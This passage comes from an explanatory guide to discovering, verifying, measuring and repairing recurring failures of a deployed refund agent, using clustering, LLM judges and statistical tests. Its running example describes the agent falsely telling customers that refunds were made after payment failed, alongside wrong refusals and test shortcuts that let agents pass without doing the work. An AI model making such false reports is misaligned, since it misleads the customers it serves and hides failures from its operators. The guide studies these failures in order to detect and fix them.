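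The comparison can only find faults that affect the ratings, though. False promises of a refund occur in 3.8% of the refund agent's thumbs-down runs (40 of 1,040) and 3.1% of its thumbs-up runs (85 of 2,760), so a method that looks for differences between the groups would probably dismiss them, even though they are the agent's most common hidden failure. If reviewers first corrected the labels using payment records, false promises would appear only among the failures.

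### Rare failures and runs with two faults

A run can also contain more than one fault. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a refund for a damaged kettle, gives in when the customer protests, and then promises a refund after the payment has failed. If one account describes both faults, its embedding might be about (0.50, 0.50). That is at least 0.3 from every run in the example, so density clustering would treat it as noise. With k = 2, k-means would put it in the damaged-goods cluster by a small margin, and the false promise would not be counted.

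When a run has several faults, the solution is to write a separate description of each one and cluster the descriptions instead of the runs. A run can then appear in more than one cluster, so the cluster totals may add up to more than the number of failed runs.

| Method | What happens to a rare failure | What happens to a run with two faults |
|---|---|---|
| Reading by hand | The sample may not include it, but one case is enough to notice it. | The reader can record both. |
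| Fixed taxonomy | Reviewers can count it if a category exists. | Both count if categories can overlap. |
| k-means | It usually joins a larger cluster. | It joins the nearest cluster. |
| Density clustering | It becomes noise if the group is too small. | It may become noise. |
| Model assigning one trace at a time | It can start a new cluster. | One fault is lost if the model must pick a single cluster. |
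| Describing the difference between groups | It changes the difference very little. | It can match several descriptions. |

These outcomes also depend on the instructions. The prompt in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* requires mutually exclusive categories, limits their number and forbids vague ones such as "Other". These rules produce a clean list but may force a rare failure into an unsuitable category. The model may also ignore ambiguous cases, so some failures could be missing from the result. The shop would do better to keep an "unassigned" group and have someone read a sample of it each month. Rare failures are likely to collect there until there are enough similar cases to form a cluster.

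### Testing methods against known patterns

A list of discovered patterns is hard to judge without knowing what it should contain. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions that already had category labels. They found categories in which a model often failed, hid the labels, and tested whether four methods could rediscover those categories.

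The researchers measured each category's coverage and error ratio:

coverage = errors in the category / all errors

error ratio = errors in the category / correct answers in the category

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,500 late returns of damaged goods in a month and wrongly refuses 900. The coverage is 900 / 12,000, or 7.5%, and the error ratio is 900 / 600, or 1.5. The broader category "late returns" would cover more errors, but its error ratio would be lower because most of the refusals would be correct. Stringham and colleagues counted a category as a known failure pattern if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model was wrong at least a third of the time.

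The questions came from MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school mathematics problems, and from the mathematics and health parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The four methods were:

- **Direct**, which gave GPT-4o all the questions that the model had got wrong and had it describe what they shared;
- **D5**, which compared the wrong answers with the right ones;
- **IntegrAI**, which clustered embeddings, described each cluster, and refined the description using similar cases from outside it;
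- **Mapper graphs**, which divided the embeddings into overlapping groups and merged neighbouring groups when this increased coverage multiplied by error ratio.

For each known pattern, another model, o3-mini, scored the best-matching description from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). Its scores for the direct method agreed closely with a human's. Stringham and colleagues consider a description that scores 4 detailed enough to use, while one that scores 3 often omits something important.

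| Model and questions | Known patterns | Direct | D5 | IntegrAI | Mapper graphs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, MathCAMPS | 1 | 3.00 | 2.67 | 3.00 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MathCAMPS | 5 | 3.67 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 3.00 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, MathCAMPS | 7 | 2.86 | 3.29 | 3.00 | 3.62 |
| Claude 3 Opus, MathCAMPS | 4 | 3.92 | 3.33 | 3.00 | 3.67 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, MathCAMPS | 7 | 3.66 | 3.43 | 3.05 | 3.00 |
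| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU mathematics | 5 | 4.47 | 2.93 | 2.40 | 4.53 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU health | 2 | 3.50 | 2.83 | 2.67 | 1.67 |

The direct method, which simply shows a model the errors, scored highest or tied for first in five of the seven tests. Mapper graphs, which use clustering, scored highest in the other two. Neither approach was reliable. When the methods also received the tested model's reasoning, some scores rose and others fell. Where scores fell, the descriptions tended to become general remarks about complexity or the number of steps. Accounts of agent runs could go wrong in the same way, which is another reason to keep them short and specific.

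The test is probably weaker evidence about agents than the scores suggest. Its known patterns were mathematical skills and school subjects, so a method could do well by grouping questions by topic, but finding that an agent fetches the wrong policy requires grouping by fault. The scoring also does not penalize false discoveries, so a method could list many patterns that do not exist and still score well. The model that wrote the descriptions was from 2024, so a current one might do better.

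In a separate study, the researchers tested whether such descriptions helped people predict if a model would answer questions correctly. Eighteen of twenty participants predicted more accurately after reading automatically generated descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses. But prediction accuracy fell from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning, and from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios. Participants appeared to apply descriptions that did not clearly fit those questions. A reviewer using a vague cluster name to label new runs could make the same mistake.

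### Searching a whole collection of traces

An automated system can also propose patterns first and then look for them in every trace. *Insights Generator* divides this work among several language-model agents. "Scouts" read samples and suggest patterns. "Investigators" each take one suggestion, check all the traces for it, and report it as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A coordinating agent decides whether to run more scouts or investigators, then writes a report that gives each confirmed pattern's frequency and cites example traces.

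One report covered an agent that used Python to answer difficult academic questions. In 94 of the 112 failed runs that used Python (84%), the code ran without errors but implemented the wrong mathematical model. The agent cross-checked its work in 19 runs but never detected the mistake, because the checks relied on the same wrong model. A search for error messages would have missed this pattern.

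A run can match several suggested patterns, so the method can handle runs with two faults. The scouts can still miss a rare failure if none of them reads a run that contains it. The number of scouts rose with the budget, from one at $10 to about eight at $50.

The researchers tested whether these reports helped people improve an agent. Twelve software engineers had 90 minutes each to modify an agent that edits spreadsheets. Six received a report from the new system, and six received one that Claude Code, a coding agent, produced using several subagents. None knew which system had produced their report.

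| Agent | Before changes | After Claude Code's report | After the new system's report |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spreadsheet tasks (6 engineers per report) | 27.0% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Long professional tasks (8 engineers per report) | 19.4% | 18.4% | 20.5% |

The difference between the reports was statistically significant for spreadsheets (p = 0.016) but narrowly missed significance for the harder tasks (p = 0.053). All engineers in a group used the same report, so one unusually good or bad report could have affected the whole group. When 12 experts rated the individual findings for spreadsheets, the two systems scored almost the same, 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5. The experts also agreed very little with each other, so their ratings cannot explain why one report was more useful.

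*Insights Generator* also offers some evidence that models need to read the individual traces. The researchers built simpler systems that applied statistical tests or clustering to 40 to 60 measured features of each trace, then had a model write up the results. These reports won none of 48 comparisons with the full system's reports, as judged by a language model. In another test, a coding agent used the reports to repair an agent that performs long professional tasks. The unmodified agent solved about 31 of 144 tasks. The repaired agent solved 34 with the full system under a $50 budget, but only 19 when the researchers removed the tool that extracts information from each trace. Each version ran only once, but the drop to 19 was much larger than the normal variation between runs.

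These studies used graders to decide which runs had failed. Customer ratings would make the comparison less clear. Suppose a behaviour occurs in half of the refund agent's failures and in none of its successes. It would appear in only 29% of thumbs-down runs, because 42% of those runs are successes.

The analysis can be affordable. Analyzing the spreadsheet or academic runs cost an average of about $44 and took 48 minutes. Analyzing runs of the long professional tasks cost about $174 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $19 with GLM-5.3 Flash, an open model.

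### OpenAI's feedback system

OpenAI's feedback system combines a taxonomy with a search for new clusters. Stuart Sy, an engineer at OpenAI, described it at a 2026 conference held by Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI. The system collects support tickets, message ratings, social media posts and other complaints in one place. A language model also extracts complaints from the conversations of users who have agreed to let OpenAI train on their data. Sy said this increased the amount of usable feedback by two to three times.

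The taxonomy covers known problems. ZenML's *Scaling User Feedback Analysis with LLM-Powered Classification and Clustering* (2026), another summary of the talk, gives the example of a complaint filed under "Response Quality", then "Relevance", then "Style". Teams can track the number of complaints at each level and see whether a category grows after a release.

To find new problems, the system embeds recent complaints, such as those from the past week, and runs a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the k complaints with the most similar embeddings to a given one. If many complaints have very close neighbours, they may share a cause. The system looks for groups that are large and coherent enough, and a language model helps assess them. Neither summary gives the thresholds for size and coherence or the number of groups that turn out to be real.

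The same search can start from a single complaint. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, found related feedback and conversations after someone forwarded a screenshot of an image that had displayed incorrectly in ChatGPT's voice mode. This approach helps find failures too rare to form their own cluster. More common failures are also easy to overlook. In Arize's *Why better models don't fix every agent failure*, Sy recalls a system in which one in every 30 to 50 conversations stopped without an error message. At the refund agent's volume, that would be 2,000 to 3,300 runs a month, but it would hardly change an average quality score.

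Sy illustrated the limits of a taxonomy with ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins, trolls and other creatures where they did not belong. A complaint about this might count as a style or relevance problem, and the total for that category might rise without anyone learning why. "What if you have no goblin node?" Sy asked, meaning a category in the taxonomy. A nearest-neighbour search could group the goblin complaints without one. Once reviewers have confirmed a new cluster, they can name it and add it to the taxonomy.

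It is less clear that the system discovered the goblins. ZenML writes that clustering was essential to finding them, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a different history and does not mention clustering. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins and gremlins suggested including those words in the investigation. OpenAI then found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%.

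The number did not seem alarming until users and employees noticed another increase with GPT-5.4. OpenAI then compared groups of conversations and found that the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style of reply, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. It mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The comparison led the investigators to the reward that OpenAI had used to train the personality.

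Other evidence for OpenAI's methods is encouraging but limited. An earlier internal tool sorted millions of support tickets a year into categories and used GPT-5 to write reports about them. OpenAI (2025) reports that the tool's results matched manual classifications, but gives no figures. Sheahan found that clustered diagnoses of ChatGPT conversations reproduced known differences between models, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o. This is a useful check, but it only tests whether clustering can recover problems people had already noticed.

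## Checking that a pattern is real and how common it is

Suppose one of the refund agent's clusters now has the name "asks again for an order number that the customer has already given". This may be a genuine fault. It may also be a handful of unrelated runs that a language model summarised in similar words, or something that happens just as often when customers are satisfied. Before engineers spend time on the cluster, the shop should check whether:

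- reviewers who have not seen the ratings recognise the behaviour from its description and agree on which runs show it;
- the behaviour recurs in runs that nobody used to find it;
- it is more common in runs with a thumbs-down than in runs with a thumbs-up;
- engineers can reproduce it on purpose.

A serious failure may not pass all of these checks. The refund agent's false promises do not pass the comparison of ratings.

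### Recognising the pattern in new runs

To test a description, the shop can give it to two reviewers with traces from the cluster, the most similar runs outside it, and a random sample. The shop should hide the ratings, as in the random audit. If the reviewers often disagree, the description may be unclear. For example, it may not specify whether asking a customer to confirm an order number counts as asking for it again.

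Disagreement can also mean that one reviewer missed something. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Two people independently checked 80 test conversations for defects, without seeing any automatic scores. They agreed on 90% of the conversations, with a kappa of 0.61. One flagged 15 conversations and the other flagged 9, including 8 that both flagged. In seven of the eight disagreements, one person had overlooked a real defect.

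Some of the traces used to check a pattern should be new, since a language model can find a description that fits almost any five runs. The shop can set aside a quarter of its rated runs before clustering, or wait for the next month's. Zhang and colleagues recorded a pattern only if it recurred across several conversations, kinds of request or languages. In their largest review, a separate verifier tried to refute each of 147 suspected problems, confirming 85 and refuting 22.

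### Comparing thumbs-down with thumbs-up

The odds ratio measures how strongly a behaviour is associated with bad ratings. Let a be the number of thumbs-down runs that show the behaviour and b the number that do not. Let c and d be the same counts for thumbs-up runs. Then

odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d).

A ratio of 1 means the behaviour is equally common in both groups. An approximate 95% interval comes from taking the natural logarithm of the ratio, adding and subtracting 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and exponentiating the two results.

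Suppose the shop checks three candidate patterns in the next month's ratings, which happen to have the same totals as before.

| Behaviour (invented figures) | Thumbs-down runs (of 1,040) | Thumbs-up runs (of 2,760) | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asks again for an order number already given | 104 | 30 | 10.1 | 6.7 to 15.3 |
| Handles a refund request after 30 days | 312 | 828 | 1.0 | 0.86 to 1.17 |
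| Promises a refund that it has not made | 40 | 85 | 1.26 | 0.86 to 1.85 |

For the order number, the odds ratio is (104 / 936) / (30 / 2,730), or about 10. Customers clearly dislike runs in which this happens, but the repeated question may not be the reason. Long conversations give the agent more chances to repeat a question, and they may annoy customers even when it doesn't. The shop can check by calculating the odds ratio separately for short and long conversations.

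"Refunds after 30 days" appears in 30% of both thumbs-up and thumbs-down conversations, so it is a topic rather than a fault. But within this topic, the agent wrongly refuses refunds for damaged goods, and the many late returns it handles correctly hide this fault in the comparison. The shop should therefore look for narrower patterns before discarding the cluster.

The false promise would also look harmless, because its interval includes 1 and the ratings are therefore consistent with no association. Ten times as many ratings would narrow the interval to about 1.1 to 1.4, but the pattern would still rank far below the repeated question, even though asking for an order number twice wastes a few seconds and a false promise can leave a customer without $80. The odds ratio reflects what customers complain about, which may have little to do with how much harm the agent does.

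A low odds ratio is therefore a good reason to drop a cluster only if customers could have noticed the behaviour before rating. For behaviour they could not have noticed by then, the shop should compare failures and successes from its random audit. Among the 400 audited runs, false promises would appear in about 20 of the 48 failures and none of the 352 successes.

### Testing many clusters at once

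Suppose the shop tests 50 clusters and none of them is related to the ratings. At the usual 5% significance level, two or three would still appear to differ between the groups by chance. If the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one false discovery.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the behaviour were equally common in both groups. With a significance level of 0.05 and 50 tests, a cluster would need a p-value below 0.001. This keeps the chance of even one false discovery below 5%, but it can miss many real patterns.

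The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. It keeps the share of accepted patterns that are false at 5% or less on average. The analyst sorts the 50 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at rank k with a limit of 0.05 × k / 50. The analyst then accepts the last cluster whose p-value is at or below its limit, along with every cluster before it in the list.

| Rank (invented figures) | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
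|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | below 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 3 | 0.0021 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 4 | 0.0035 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

If the other 45 clusters also miss their limits, Bonferroni accepts two clusters and Benjamini-Hochberg accepts four. Benjamini-Hochberg usually suits the shop better, because a false discovery only wastes some reviewing time. The shop needs to count every cluster it tested, including those it discarded, as well as any descriptions it reworded after a disappointing result.

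Neither correction helps detect failures that customers cannot see. The false promise, for example, has a p-value of about 0.24, so it would not be statistically significant even without a correction.

### Reproducing a failure on purpose

Engineers could try to reproduce the false promise by running a copy of the agent with invented orders and a payment system that rejects every refund. If the agent still tells customers that their money is on its way, the engineers have a repeatable test.

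*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automates this approach. It starts with a benchmark task that an agent failed. A language model explains what the agent did wrong, when, under what condition, and what it should have done instead. The system then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the condition but change details such as the subject, the data or the output format. For example, if an agent analysed a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling might ask it to query a database and save the result.

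The same agent attempts each sibling task three times, and a language model judges whether the mistake recurred. The mistake counts as recurring in a sibling task if it appears in at least one of the three attempts. Huang and colleagues classify the mistake as agent behaviour if it recurs in at least two-thirds of the sibling tasks, and as task-specific if it recurs in none. Either classification requires at least three sibling tasks.

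The system produced 239 explanations in this experiment and tested 119 of them within its budget.

| Result of the sibling tests | Explanations | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recurred in at least two-thirds of siblings | 20 | 17% |
| Recurred in fewer | 26 | 22% |
| Never recurred | 48 | 40% |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 | 21% |

Only about one in six tested explanations met the criterion, which is a good reason not to accept a model's account of a failure just because it sounds plausible. But some of the 48 that never recurred may be real but infrequent faults. If an agent makes a mistake in 10% of attempts under the relevant condition, the mistake has a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of not appearing in nine attempts and an 18% chance of meeting the criterion. Engineers would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing such a mistake at least once.

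The siblings also all keep the suspected condition. Running similar tasks without it would show whether it matters. For example, if the payment system accepts refunds and the agent still promises a refund that it never requests, rejected payments cannot be the whole explanation.

Test tasks can be faulty. Over 1,451 rounds of building tasks, basic checks rejected 349 candidates because they failed a correct solution or passed one that did nothing. A language model then reviewed the remaining candidates and rejected another 638. The most common problem was a shortcut that let an agent pass without doing the intended work. The refund agent's test would have this flaw if it only checked whether the reply contained "refunded", because a false claim would pass.

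Huang and colleagues also grouped failures and wrote descriptions of them. They collected 1,244 failures across 22 combinations of models and supporting software, and formed 565 groups. Of these, 536 had a description that fit every failure in the group and none of the similar ones outside it. Most of the 565 groups are not patterns in the sense used here, because 361 (64%) contained a single failure. Sibling tests classified the mistake as agent behaviour in only 33 groups (6%).

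The descriptions were fairly specific. Two people each compared 30 failures with their assigned descriptions and with similar descriptions from other groups. On average, they accepted 90% of the assigned descriptions and rejected 83% of the alternatives. In an automated test on failures that the system had set aside before grouping, a model confirmed 88.5% of the assignments. This figure is weaker evidence because the same model had made the assignments, and the figure excludes failures that it assigned to no group.

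### Symptoms and causes

Even a pattern that engineers can reproduce may have several causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Bug | What went wrong | What users could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs. | Worse answers, often several in a row, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server |
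| Output corruption, from 25 August | A faulty setting made very unlikely words likely. | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Compiler bug, from late August | The software that selects the next word sometimes dropped the most probable one. | Inconsistent quality, even when repeating the same prompt |

The routing error at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic made the error more common, and it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour, two days later. Many more users noticed problems, while others saw none. The bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random variation and did not point to a single cause.

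Standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read, especially when users had not submitted them as feedback. The engineers never reproduced the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Reproducing a failure is strong evidence that it exists, but a failure can be real even if engineers cannot reproduce it.

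A similar problem affected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes affected different users at different times, and together they looked like a general decline. One change should have deleted the agent's old reasoning once after a long break, but a bug deleted it again on every later turn. Users reported that the agent had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints about reaching usage limits too quickly. Clustering the complaints by what users described would probably have split this bug across two clusters.

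Clustering by symptom could also group together runs in which the refund agent repeated its question for different reasons. The shop can check for this by splitting the runs by version, time and tool result. Suppose that in 70 of the 104 thumbs-down runs, the order lookup rejected the order number because the customer typed it with a hyphen. In the other 34, the conversation was so long that the agent's software removed the message containing the number. The pattern would then have two causes, and retraining the model wouldn't fix either of them.

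### Estimating how common a pattern is

Because of selection bias, the rated runs cannot show how common a pattern is across all 100,000 runs. User reports on Pinterest, an image-sharing service, have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. Across Pinterest's policies, that estimate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

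The shop can instead have an LLM judge, a language model prompted to look for one property, read every trace. For false promises, the prompt might ask whether the agent told the customer that it had made a refund when the tool results show no successful payment. The judge will make mistakes, but the shop can correct for them with the formula used earlier for ratings:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

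Suppose the judge flags 6.85% of 100,000 runs. Reviewers find that it catches 80% of runs with a false promise and wrongly flags 3% of the others. The true share of runs with a false promise is then (0.0685 − 0.03) / (0.80 − 0.03), or 5%, which is about 5,000 runs. The judge flagged about 4,000 of these, along with about 2,850 runs without a false promise.

The correction works much better here than for thumbs-down ratings because the judge's J (its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate) is 0.77, compared with 0.045 for customers. But Fiedler found a J of only 0.09 for one grader, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so that grader may have done no better than chance.

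### Judges that notice but do not report

If the judge flags no runs, the correction formula estimates the true rate as zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates, so it cannot account for failures the judge missed. In one set of 100 conversations, Zhang and colleagues found 23 distinct defects by hand, but the ordering agent's automatic quality check passed every conversation.

The language model behind the check wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the customer's basket or the step where the customer confirms an order. But the model could only score the agent's understanding of the request, its brand voice and its personalisation, so it recorded 113 of the 114 as problems with brand voice. The scores also did not affect whether a conversation passed, because the check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not respond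 or broke a fixed rule.

The shop can avoid this by asking the judge about one named pattern at a time and counting its answers directly. It should also give the judge the whole trace. Zhang and colleagues found that the check was least likely to catch defects that require comparing several turns, such as when an agent loses track of which order the customer agreed to. Their results come from one company's agent and generated conversations that deliberately included many such cases, so the check might miss fewer problems in ordinary use.

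### How uncertain the estimate is

The estimate of 5% is uncertain because the shop measured the judge's error rates on a limited number of runs. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the variance, which for the refund agent is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² · f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² · h(1 − h)/m₁] / (h − f)².

The judge read n runs and flagged a fraction p of them. The estimated true rate of the pattern is π. Reviewers measured the judge's hit rate, h, on m₁ runs with the pattern and its false-alarm rate, f, on m₀ runs without it.

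Suppose reviewers labelled 50 runs that contain a false promise and 200 that don't. The 95% margin of error is then about 3 percentage points, so the true rate could be between 2% and 8%. About 94% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the judge's false-alarm rate, because 95% of all runs do not contain a false promise. Having the judge read more runs would therefore barely help. If a better prompt cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, the margin would shrink to 1.8 points.

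*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments from different reviewers of scientific papers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, the model caught 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of the 94 others. That is also a false-alarm rate of about 3%, but with so few pairs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 9%. Using 1% in the formula would put the refund agent's true rate at about 7%, while using 9% would give a negative number.

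The shop can also estimate the uncertainty by simulation. It draws plausible values for the flagged rate and both error rates, applies the formula, repeats this thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results. Two details matter:

- **Related cases should stay together.** *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* resampled whole papers, because comments on the same paper are related. The shop should likewise resample customers if some of them have several runs.
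- **A perfect score on a small sample does not prove that a judge is perfect.** *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) draws the error rates from distributions that still allow for mistakes when the labelled sample contains none.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* also counts how many labels would have to change to erase a difference between two conditions. In one comparison, it was 7 of 600 labels. The shop could use the same check before concluding that a pattern is more common in one version of the agent than in another.

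### Getting more from the reviewers' time

Adding a judge does not always give a more precise estimate than using only the human labels needed to calibrate it. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two models. None would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, even the smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better than human labels alone.

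The refund agent's judge has the same problem. If reviewers can label 250 runs, the margin of error depends on how the shop uses those labels.

| Use of 250 reviewed runs (invented figures) | Margin of error |
|---|---:|
| Measure the judge's error rates on 50 runs with the pattern and 200 without, then correct the flagged rate | 3.0 points |
| Count false promises in 250 random runs, without a judge | 2.7 points |
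| Adjust the count from 250 random runs using the judge's flags (PPI++) | 2.0 points |
| Review 65 flagged and 185 unflagged runs, then weight the results | 1.6 points |

In the last method, the judge only helps choose which runs people review. Suppose reviewers find false promises in 38 of the 65 flagged runs and 2 of the 185 unflagged ones. Weighting each group's rate of false promises by the group's share of all runs gives 0.0685 × 38/65 + 0.9315 × 2/185, or 5%. The shop doesn't need to know the judge's hit rate or false-alarm rate, but it needs to review enough unflagged runs, because finding one more false promise among the 185 would raise the estimate by half a percentage point.

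The correction formula is still useful when the shop cannot label a new random sample. Lee and colleagues show that it remains valid if the pattern is more common in the labelled runs than in current traffic, provided the judge's error rates have not changed. PPI++ and a simple count do not remain valid in that case. As with ratings, though, a new version of the agent may change the judge's error rates.

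Rare patterns are harder to measure. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, a violation occurs in 0.1% of cases and the labelling model also has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, so about half of what it flags is wrong. Pinterest therefore designs its prompts mainly to avoid false alarms, while requiring a minimum hit rate. It applies the correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate. The refund agent's judge is far above that threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 3% and a measured rate of 6.85%.

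Pinterest also draws more of its daily sample from content that other models flag as risky, then weights the results to represent all views. It measures the labelling model's error rates on a subsample drawn in the same way, because a convenient set of examples might be easier or harder to label than the content people see. When the measured prevalence rises unexpectedly, the team reruns the model on the same items and sends the most influential ones to experts before accepting that the rise is real.

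## Repairing the agent and confirming the repair

The shop has now confirmed several patterns and has to decide which to repair first. It can rank them by multiplying the number of runs each pattern affects by the average harm per affected run.

### Ranking by harm

| Pattern (invented figures) | Thumbs-down | Runs affected per month | Average harm per run | Harm per month |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
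| Asks again for an order number already given | 104 | 4,000 | $0.50 | $2,000 |
| Applies the ordinary return period to damaged goods | 72 | 900 | $80 | $72,000 |
| Promises a refund that it has not made | 40 | 5,000 | $40 | $200,000 |

A false promise costs customers $40 on average if half of them notice the missing $80 and eventually get it. Ranking the failures by harm puts the false promise first and the repeated question last, the reverse of their ranking by complaints. The estimate of 5,000 false promises is uncertain, but even 2,000, the low end of the widest range estimated earlier, would cost customers $80,000 and keep the false promise first.

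Some harms, such as sending a customer's address to a stranger, can't sensibly be valued in money. The shop may want to repair the failures that cause them immediately, however rare they are.

Engineers can also estimate severity from the traces. *From Noisy Traces to Root Causes* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents STRACE, a system that calculates how often the whole task fails when a given part of the agent reports an error. Engineers don't need to estimate cost to use this method, but they do need a correct record of the outcome. If the shop's log counted a false promise as a completed refund, the fault would look harmless.

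### Matching the repair to the cause

Changing a tool or its code works well for faults that happen the same way every time. For the order numbers typed with a hyphen, engineers can make the lookup ignore hyphens, which is more reliable than prompting the agent to remove them. The long conversations in which the agent lost the number need a separate fix. Code changes can have side effects too. If engineers made the payment tool retry every rejected refund, a customer whose first refund was only delayed could be paid twice.

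A prompt change is appropriate when the agent has the right tools but lacks an instruction or misreads one. The shop could tell the agent to fetch the damaged-goods policy whenever a customer reports damage, but the agent might then also apply that policy to customers who dropped the blender themselves.

Some agents have a memory, a set of notes from past runs that the software includes in later runs. A stored rule suits facts that the model cannot know in advance, such as that one supplier's blenders often have a faulty lid. But it can also spread one person's mistake to everyone. The customer who returned a coat after 45 days called the policy ridiculous. If software turned that complaint into the rule "accept returns for 45 days", the agent would apply it to every customer. A system that wrote one rule per thumbs-down would write 440 rules a month from runs in which the agent had done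 nothing wrong.

The shop should therefore base general rules only on confirmed patterns, record which runs led to each rule, and give each rule an expiry date. A customer's personal preference, such as wanting short replies, can stay in that customer's notes.

The shop can add a check that runs before any action that is costly or hard to undo. For example, software could hold back any reply that reports a refund until a successful payment is on record. This would prevent the harm even if nobody knew why the agent made false promises. The drawback is that the check can also hold back truthful replies. If 40,000 replies a month truthfully report a refund and the check wrongly holds back 2% of them, 800 customers wait for no reason. Staff who have to release these replies may also start approving everything without looking.

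Training the agent on targeted examples suits errors of judgment that persist when its instructions and tools are sound. This repair usually takes the most work and can change behaviour unrelated to the fault.

### Turning rated runs into tests

Before releasing a repair, the shop should test it on a regression set, which consists of saved cases of the known failure. Langfuse's *Turn user feedback on AI responses into evaluation datasets* recommends treating every negative rating as a candidate test case. A reviewer still has to confirm that each run failed, or the set will penalise correct refusals. The reviewer also has to write the correct answer, because the trace contains only the answer the customer disliked.

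Langfuse advises saving a dated version of the test set after each change to it, so engineers can compare two results on the same cases. It also suggests testing every software change on a small set of tens to low hundreds of cases, and running a larger set on a schedule.

To test for false promises, engineers can reuse the test payment system that rejects every refund, along with the order record and the policy in force on the day of the original run. The agent passes if it tells the customer about the problem or hands the case to a colleague. The tests should also include refunds that succeed, because otherwise an agent that never confirmed a refund would pass them all.

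Engineers should run each case several times. They should also keep some cases hidden from whoever writes the repair, because it is easy to write a prompt that works only on the examples one has seen.

### Choosing a judge from people's thumbs

Code can check whether a payment went through, but deciding whether a reply promises a refund usually requires an LLM judge. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, built a tool called EvalGen that uses thumbs ratings to choose such checks. It works as follows:

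1. A language model suggests criteria for a good output, such as a word limit, and a developer edits the list.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion, as code or as a prompt for a judge.
3. The developer gives a sample of outputs a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches these grades.

EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets every criterion, so a check that fails it moves down the ranking. The score for a check, or for a whole set of them, is

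alignment = 2h(1 − f) / (h + 1 − f),

where h is the checks' hit rate on bad outputs and f is their false-alarm rate on good ones.

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on a medical task with 84 outputs and a product task with 100. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs, and the team gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs from each task.

| Task | Method | Checks | Bad outputs caught | Good outputs wrongly failed | Alignment |
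|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Extracting facts from doctor–patient calls | EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| | Fully automatic method | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Writing product descriptions | EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| | Fully automatic method | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |

Human input helped on one task and reduced the number of checks on both. But EvalGen's hit rate minus its false-alarm rate was only 0.23 and 0.34 on the two tasks, compared with 0.77 for the judge in the refund example. Newer models would probably write better checks than GPT-4 did, but 16 grades are still too few to show that a judge is reliable.

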